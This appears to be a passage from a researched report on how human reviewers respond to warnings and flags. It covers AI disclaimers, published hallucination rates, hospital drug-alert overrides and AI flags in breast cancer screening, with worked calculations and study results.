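The evidence is mixed on whether such lines have any effect. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites some studies in which disclaimers made people more cautious and less likely to rely on AI too much. It also cites evidence that disclaimers often make no difference to experienced users, who would include most people who check AI outputs for a living.

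In *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory study by Todkar (2026), 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. The disclaimer appeared in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Where and how it appeared made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.40 for bold type, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for ordinary type.

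The average rating was 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People can't have been influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, so these ratings are poor evidence about what disclaimers do. In their comments, some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. If many users react this way, a disclaimer could raise trust in the answers it is supposed to make them question, but a few comments can't show how common the reaction is.

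How an experiment measures success also matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, groups the experiments by whether they focused on scepticism, verification or reliance. Todkar's participants could only report their opinions. A disclaimer helps a reviewer if it leads to more checking, or to checks on the right outputs, and a change in scepticism alone is not evidence of either. For instance, Clayton and colleagues' general warning about false news made people more sceptical but did not improve their judgment.

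### Training reviewers on known failures

An organisation can teach its reviewers the AI's weaknesses in advance instead of showing a description beside each item. The reviewers must then remember each weakness and recognise when it applies. The participants in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment had an easier task because the descriptions appeared where they were relevant.

Even so, those participants seem to have needed practice. In the review task, people with descriptions started out no more accurate than people with the AI alone, but they improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each item, or 18 points over the session. In the bird task, they improved by about 9 points. These were the only significant improvements in any group. This suggests that training should include practice on real outputs as well as a list of weaknesses. Cabrera and colleagues cite a method that teaches people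 through examples from regions where a model fails, which they see as a way to cover failures that nobody has yet described.

The kind of training matters too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* includes an experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which the training was in prompt engineering, the skill of writing effective instructions for an AI. The experiment measured how far the consultants relied on AI for tasks beyond its abilities. But someone can know how to get better answers from an AI without knowing which ones to doubt. The specific tips and inoculation training that researchers have tested against false news are closer to what reviewers need.

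Trainers also need to find out what the failures are. Cabrera and colleagues suggest asking users to report them. However, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures. Training material based only on complaints in conversations would leave out most failures, perhaps including the ones reviewers most need to learn about, since nobody else is catching them. Asking users directly might reveal more, but someone would also have to examine conversations without complaints.

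### What a published error rate can do

Some general warnings are numbers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge in business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

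In autumn 2026, AI models differed widely in how often they guessed on questions they could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, even though only one model had greater factual knowledge.

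It would be easy to read 59% as the share of the model's answers that are wrong, but the rate leaves out all the questions it got right. A reviewer who has an answer in front of them needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. If a is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, h is the hallucination rate, and partial answers count as no answer, then:

share of given answers that are wrong = h(1 − a) / [a + h(1 − a)]

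The numerator is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. The denominator is that share plus the share it gets right. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 test questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is an estimate based on its net score of 48, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Partial or no answer | Share of given answers that are wrong |
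|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 653 | about 173 | about 173 | 21% |

These figures could help an organisation choose a model. Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 73 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 127 more wrong ones. Whether the extra right answers are worth the extra wrong ones depends on how easily reviewers can catch the errors, and on who deals with the questions left unanswered. An organisation that already uses both models could check more of Claude's answers, since each check would be about three times as likely to find an error as a check of Gemini's.

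The rate is much less useful to a reviewer who handles only one model. It may lead their employer to pay for more checking, but it doesn't help them choose which answers to check. If they can check 100 of Claude's roughly 826 answers, they will find about 21 errors on average, the same as if they chose at random without knowing the rate.

Results by subject could be more useful, because a reviewer can recognise a question about law or health. Artificial Analysis publishes a colour-coded chart of scores in each field, but the colours compare different models within a field. Green in the law column marks the model that did best in law, even though law could be that model's weakest subject. A reviewer deciding which answers to check first would need to compare one model's error rates across subjects.

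The numbers also depend heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so errors are probably less common in everyday use than in the table. Developers may also revise their own figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI boosted some of GPT-6 Astra's metrics and continued to change others after the launch. A model can also have a low rate without having much knowledge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate on the test, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

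### When the model changes

A description of where a model tends to fail applies to one version and can be wrong for the next. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the revised test that autumn, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an older version's rate is an upper limit for a newer one.

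Updates can also bring new kinds of weakness. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a question-answering test about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Reviewers who had learned the older model's usual errors would have had no particular reason to look for omissions.

A reviewer who follows an outdated warning can find fewer bad outputs than one who checks at random. In the worked example, a reviewer with 300 checks found nine bad outputs by checking only the class of 1,000 that the warning covered. Suppose an update removes this weakness but creates an equally large one in a different class of 1,000. The old class now holds only about two of the 50 bad outputs, so 300 checks there would find fewer than one on average, compared with 1.5 for random checks.

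The reviewer would at least notice that the checks had almost stopped finding errors, but someone who acts on a description without checking gets no such signal. In the fake-review task, always reversing the AI's answer on reviews with many exclamation marks would be right 80% of the time. If an update raised the AI's accuracy on those reviews to 95%, reversing its answers would be right only 5% of the time.

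Cabrera and colleagues propose that developers repeat their tests after each update and release new descriptions with the new model. But people may be slow to absorb these descriptions. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which examines how people revise their beliefs about an AI after feedback, separates three problems. People may not change their stated belief, they may change it too little, or they may change it but keep relying on the AI as before. To find out whether a new description has worked, a developer would have to look at what reviewers do with the AI's outputs as well as what they say about the AI.

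Descriptions of broad types of failure should last longer than descriptions of specific ones. Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures in their set of conversations into eight broad types, then replaced the original chatbot responses, which dated from around 2024, with responses from three newer models. Failures became much less common, but the mix of types seemed stable. Knowing what kinds of mistake chatbots make may therefore still help reviewers after error rates change. But broad types give reviewers less help in deciding what to check. A warning that an AI confuses two species of woodpecker is easier to act on, though a single update could make it obsolete.

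## Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software checks each drug order a doctor enters against the patient's record and a database of rules. If the order breaks a rule, an alert appears before the order goes through. These alerts are per-instance flags, and hospitals have logged millions of them. Unlike most people who check an AI's work, the doctor who sees the alert also wrote the order, and often knows things about the patient that the software has no data on.

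*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how allergy alerts work at a large hospital in Alabama. An alert appears if the patient's record lists an allergy to the drug ordered, to another drug in the same class (such as morphine when the order is for codeine), or to a drug that might cause a similar reaction. The alert halts the order. The doctor can accept the alert, or override it and go ahead with the order by picking a reason from a list. Other alerts warn of interactions between two drugs, excessive doses, duplicate orders or drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys.

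### How often clinicians override alerts

The Alabama hospital's software raised 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than one in ten alerts concerned the exact drug named in the allergy record.

The widely cited range of 49% to 96% for override rates comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers. The range covers drug safety alerts in general, not just interaction alerts. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) reprints the table from which the range is drawn. The 49% comes from a five-year study of allergy alerts, in which the rate rose to 73%. The 96% is the rate for interaction alerts of medium severity in a primary care study. Interaction alerts alone ranged from 57% to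 96%, apart from one study that reported 35% but counted some interactions in a separate category. The range omits alerts for serious overdoses, which doctors at one hospital overrode 27% of the time.

Later studies mostly found rates near the top of the range. Van der Sijs observed doctors on two wards in Rotterdam who did not know the study was about alerts. About a third of their orders triggered an alert, and they overrode 91% of these alerts, including 98% of those about interactions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at another hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found a much lower rate, 60%, in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings.

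### Justified and harmful overrides

An override may be the right decision. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor the risk with blood tests. If most alerts are irrelevant, even a perfectly attentive doctor will override most of them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, based on a review of medical records. This is close to the 8.3% precision in the earlier worked example. The figure for all alerts may be higher, because the researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

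Researchers judge whether overrides were appropriate by reading patients' records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows that this share can differ widely between types of alert with similar override rates. Clinicians treating outpatients overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. In a later study of hospital inpatients, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, about 60% of all overrides were judged appropriate, but only 2.2% of those for kidney alerts were.

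Inappropriate overrides are more dangerous than appropriate ones, with 16.5 cases of actual or potential harm from a drug per 100 overrides compared with 2.74, according to figures cited by Poly and colleagues. If four in five overrides are appropriate, which is roughly what reviewers found in intensive care, 100 overrides would lead to about 3.3 such cases from the 20 inappropriate overrides and 2.2 from the 80 appropriate ones. A patient can therefore come to harm even when the doctor was right to override the alert, for example because every alternative was worse.

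One sign of inattention would be that doctors override alerts at the same rate regardless of their importance. In Alabama, doctors overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.9% of alerts about drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% of the rest. These differences would presumably be larger if doctors had weighed each alert. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that their doctors may override most alerts automatically, and some doctors told them they select a meaningless reason for overriding.

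### Overload or desensitization

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tests the two main explanations for alert fatigue against each other. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians miss the alerts that matter because they receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. To address overload, hospitals would need to cut useless alerts or simplify clinicians' work, while for desensitization they might need to retire old alerts or change how they look.

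Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference to acceptance, which counts against the simplest explanation of overload, that busy people ignore alerts. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% if each visit had one more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third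 of drug alerts were repeats.

To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination. The researchers think it fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. They concluded their results supported overload rather than desensitization.

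However, the evidence against desensitization is weak. The six reminders were a small sample that included no drug alerts, and acceptance of drug alerts was already so low that it could hardly fall further. The effect of repeats is also ambiguous. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats as uninformative alerts that add to overload, but a clinician who stops responding to repeats for the same patient could equally be desensitized, or could be sticking to an earlier decision. Ancker and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

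*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) found stronger signs of desensitization in Singapore. The study followed 1,152 doctors from the day their hospital introduced an alert about urinary catheters that had been in place for a long time. The doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds by their 60th, and they dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds.

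The researchers also calculated a "habit strength" for each doctor, which starts at zero and changes with every alert:

new habit strength = old habit strength + α × (response − old habit strength)

The response is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise habit strength from 0 to 0.65. When a doctor's habit strength was one standard deviation higher than at other times, the odds of that doctor dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher.

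Doctors may also have dismissed the alert quickly for reasons other than habit. It came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it, and a doctor saw it about eight times per patient on average. A doctor who had already decided that the catheter should stay could dismiss the alert quickly without being careless, and the formula would still increase that doctor's habit strength.

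The two studies can both be right because clinicians may accept the same share of alerts while spending less time reading them. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described both information overload and quick dismissal of badly timed alerts. Some said useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts. Automatic dismissal is also a concern for security analysts and people who approve a coding agent's actions.

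### Reminders, warnings and blocked orders

If clinicians override nearly every alert, a hospital can make the serious ones harder to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines such a system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024, the system's software flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions as breaking a rule, just under 5% of the total. The table shows what each level of alert required and how many prescriptions the hospital intercepted, meaning it did not issue them.

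| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The figure for the mandatory level is high mostly because the software blocks the prescription. It would be just as high if doctors disagreed with every alert or never read one. The hospital still issued 106 prescriptions at this level, although the rules required revision first. Some of these may have been revised versions, since the hospital included 15,410 revised prescriptions in its count of those issued.

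The warnings are better evidence of doctors' decisions, because a doctor could override one by writing a reason. Having to write a reason may have stopped some doctors from overriding out of habit, but the alert levels probably also covered different problems. Across all levels, the hospital intercepted 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency and only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. Tang and colleagues did not separate the effect of an alert's level from the effect of the problem it flagged. They also counted every interception as a success, without checking whether the rule was right for that patient.

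Pharmacists provided a second check on some warnings, but only while they were online. If they did not respond within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription. They reviewed 1.1% of the flagged prescriptions and objected to 220. Doctors rejected 60 of these objections, and 58 of the 60 prescriptions were issued.

Early in the year, the software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for the dose of a nasal spray, mometasone. In April, pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. By the new standard, it had previously missed nearly all of these prescriptions. The hospital intercepted 85% of the spray prescriptions flagged over the year. Without them, its overall interception rate would have been about 24% instead of 33%, so a hospital's rate can change considerably even if its doctors treat other alerts the same way.

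van der Sijs and colleagues reject blocking altogether, on the grounds that software cannot take over a doctor's responsibility for the patient. A block also does more damage when the alert is wrong, because it can keep a patient from a drug they need. The Shanghai hospital used it for fewer than 3% of its flags.

### What changed after hospitals revised their alerts

Removing low-value alerts is the most direct remedy for overload. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen even if the pharmacists became no more attentive. If they overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without responding differently to any of them. They would still save the time they had spent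 on the other 500.

A better test is whether patients receive fewer dangerous drugs. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial of 9,887 intensive care patients in which the software showed doctors only the interaction alerts that mattered most in intensive care. Nine Dutch units switched to this system in random order. The use of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12% to 14%, doctors monitored more of the remaining ones properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. But only five of the units had interaction alerts beforehand. The other four gained alerts, so the trial does not isolate the benefit of showing fewer alerts.

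A few alerts often account for a large share of overrides. In Rotterdam, 20 interactions accounted for 76% of all overridden interaction alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that, excluding interaction and allergy alerts, 11 of about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic caused nearly half of all overrides. One prompted doctors to verify a patient's medications, but it also appeared when a pharmacist had not finished their part of the job. Staff overrode this alert 99% of the time.

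Such alerts can be hard to remove. Of the eight alerts the Mayo Clinic team examined most closely, four existed to meet regulatory requirements. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists about turning off 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts across the Rotterdam hospital, and few turned out to be safe to drop.

Software could instead hide an alert only when the patient's history contradicts it. In Alabama, 70% of allergy alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received, and 52% concerned one they had received after the allergy went on record. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts, but they did not try it. The lower figure is safer because the higher one includes patients who received the drug only before anyone recorded the allergy, and in some cases that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later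 dose does not show that the patient tolerated the drug.

Labelling alerts by severity, without making the serious ones harder to override, has had less encouraging results. In one study in the 2006 review, clinicians overrode 89% of high-severity interaction alerts, 96% of medium ones and 85% of low ones. When van der Sijs added each alert's seriousness to its text in Rotterdam, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts, which would be an improvement only if the additional alerts they overrode did not matter.

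## AI flags in breast cancer screening

Screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays) of large numbers of women who have no symptoms. About six in every 1,000 have cancer, close to the 0.5% base rate in the earlier worked example. Radiologists may read hundreds of these images a week, nearly all of them normal. Software has marked suspicious areas for them since the late 1990s. Their problem is much the same as that of people reviewing an AI's outputs, although the flagged items are X-rays. Later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that radiologists missed.

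### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible cancers on a mammogram. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. US regulators approved CAD in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

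Early tests were promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) gave 19 radiologists 120 mammograms that earlier readers had passed as normal. Of these, 31 came from women who developed cancer within two years. The radiologists spotted the cancer in 32% of their readings of these 31 mammograms without CAD and 42% with it. But cancer cases made up a quarter of the test set, about 40 times their share in ordinary screening.

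Results in ordinary screening were worse. After seven US facilities introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth, but radiologists found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms (4.20, compared with 4.15 before). In a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, recalls rose slightly and sensitivity did not change at the centres that adopted CAD.

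Earlier studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) included many mammograms on film. Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with CAD does not explain the result.

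The number of false marks probably leads radiologists to dismiss the useful ones too. The most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues cite is that computer-aided detection (CAD) raises sensitivity by 20%, which would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. It would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the same women's images. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would see about two marks a year on cancers they would otherwise have missed, among 4,000 to 8,000 false ones. The radiologist has to dismiss nearly every mark to keep recalls at a tolerable level, and nothing distinguishes the two useful marks from the rest.

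CAD may even have done harm. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues point to earlier evidence that readers overlook a visible cancer more often if CAD has left it unmarked. They advise caution about the comparison of the 107 radiologists because it was a subgroup analysis.

### The safety net in the PRAIM study

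PRAIM, a German study, tested software that interrupts radiologists far less often. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two of the study's 119 radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either found them suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff took part in the research.

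The software gives two signals. One AI model picks out the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of the total, and tags them "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Another picks out the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". The radiologist first reads these without any marks. An alert appears only if they judge the images unsuspicious. It shows where the suspicious area is, and they must accept or reject it. The remaining examinations, nearly 40%, get no signal.

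The table follows the safety net through the group in which at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Read with AI | 260,739 |
| Suspicious enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because the radiologist had found nothing | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

About 9% of the safety net's alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Hospital drug alerts can be about as imprecise, but radiologists accepted 48% of the safety net's alerts, far more than hospital doctors usually accept. This may be partly because the alerts were rare, appearing in fewer than one examination in 100. Each alert also pointed to a particular place on the image, which the radiologist could check at once. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety net alert and 30 seconds on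 those with no signal.

The real precision may be higher than 9%, because some of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected may also have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check this by following the women for two to three years. They write that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alerts. That probably overstates the benefit, since the second radiologist might have found some of them independently.

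After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger share of recalls therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, 17.9% with AI compared with 14.9% without.

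More than half the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The rate of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Some cases of ductal carcinoma in situ would never become dangerous, so even a correct flag can expose a woman to treatment she does not need.

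### Why the groups were not comparable

In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software or their usual program, so women were not assigned to groups at random. The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing, and some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI software and switched programs for the rest. The AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together, and radiologists who used different programs had trouble viewing each other's annotations at the consensus conference. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group, so the AI group had fewer difficult cases.

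The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, a method called overlap weighting. Suppose a pair of radiologists read 90 of 100 "normal" examinations with AI and ten without. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the ten a weight of 0.9, so both groups count as nine examinations.

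Before weighting, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4), so the finding that recalls did not rise depends on the weighting. Further adjustment for age, breast density and other factors did not change the increase in cancers detected. The researchers also replaced the use of AI with a placebo that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the margin of error ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

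### A randomized trial in Sweden

Stronger evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the images. The score works as a graded flag for allocating radiologists' time, since women who seem to be at low risk get one reading instead of two.

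Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, so overdiagnosis is a less likely explanation than in PRAIM.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include those that screening missed. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that AI was not appreciably worse, as it was designed to do, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and epocrates, a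 reference service for doctors, reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI did not find more cancers simply by flagging more healthy women.

MASAI tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also took place in one country with one AI system.

### Showing a flag after the first judgment

In PRAIM, the safety net's alert appears only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, tells trainees to follow a similar order in all AI-assisted reading, forming their own view before opening the AI's output so that they do not anchor on its answer.

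An experiment with 20 students supports this advice. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained them to recognise a few tumours and then showed them 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. A tenth of the images contained a tumour. Of these, 60% had a red box marking the tumour, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. A quarter of the normal images also had a box. In one condition, the box appeared with the image, while in the other, participants answered before seeing the box and then answered again. They missed fewer tumours when the box appeared after their first answer, especially when the box was in the wrong place, and raised no more false alarms.

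Making the box optional did not work as well. In a separate experiment, participants could ask for it after their first answer, but did so on only 34% of images. They were not measurably more likely to ask when a tumour was present. People who do not know they have missed something have little reason to ask. Participants missed 32% of tumours, compared with 26% when the box appeared automatically, although their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

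Showing a flag after the reader's first search may also weaken that search. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks to appear afterwards looked at less of the image on their first pass than people who expected none. If so, the reader's first judgment is less independent of the flag than it seems.

Timing cannot be the main reason CAD failed, because US regulators already required radiologists to read each image without CAD before looking at its marks. But CAD then showed all its marks, whether or not the radiologist had already noticed the same areas. The safety net appears only when the AI rates an image as highly suspicious and the radiologist has found nothing. This removed 44% of the alerts it would otherwise have shown. PRAIM did not test showing the same alerts earlier, so it does not show how much their timing helped.

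### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion, even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

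| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestion was a complete answer that a radiologist could adopt without searching the image.

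The absence of an AI flag can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's screening programme judge 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with marks from a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Median sensitivity on these fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it. As with untagged news headlines, readers seem to have taken the lack of a flag as a sign that nothing was wrong.

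Even on 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers did better with AI, correctly passing 39% compared with 21% without it. The system scored each mark from 0 to 100 and showed those that scored 10 or more. Perhaps a low score reassured readers about an area that had worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, shows a normal mammogram with marks that scored 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly judged it suspicious without AI, but only two did with it.

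The researchers conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false marks, but should do so without adding more marks. Readers took 34 seconds over images with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none. With a given model, reducing misses means adding marks, so only a more accurate model can achieve both aims. The test set also exaggerates how often the AI misses cancers, because it was designed to include 14 missed cancers among its 40.

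Looking less at unmarked areas isn't always harmful. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists using AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. The 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and, with AI, were better at separating cancers from normal images on one overall measure (Hall, 2025). Their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change.

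A general warning about the flags can also limit automation bias. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, gave untrained participants the same kind of red boxes. Warning them that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference compared with telling them that the boxes were helpful. In a second experiment, one group read that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored, while the other read that the boxes should be used. The warned group missed fewer tumours when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms. They still benefited from correct boxes, probably because a red box is hard to ignore.

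When a tenth of the images contained a tumour instead of half, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. That is discouraging for screening, where cancers are rarer still. Kunar and Watson also gave no group neutral instructions, so some of the difference may come from the encouragement they gave the other group.

### Does a "normal" tag make readers less careful?

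Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", about half the time they spent on those with no signal. Images tagged "normal" should be easier to read, so the shorter time does not prove carelessness. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI, which would have provided a comparison.

The software assessed every woman's images, including those that radiologists read without AI. Among examinations it classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI (13 per 100,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (23 per 100,000). At the higher rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20. They may therefore have overlooked some cancers because of the "normal" tag.

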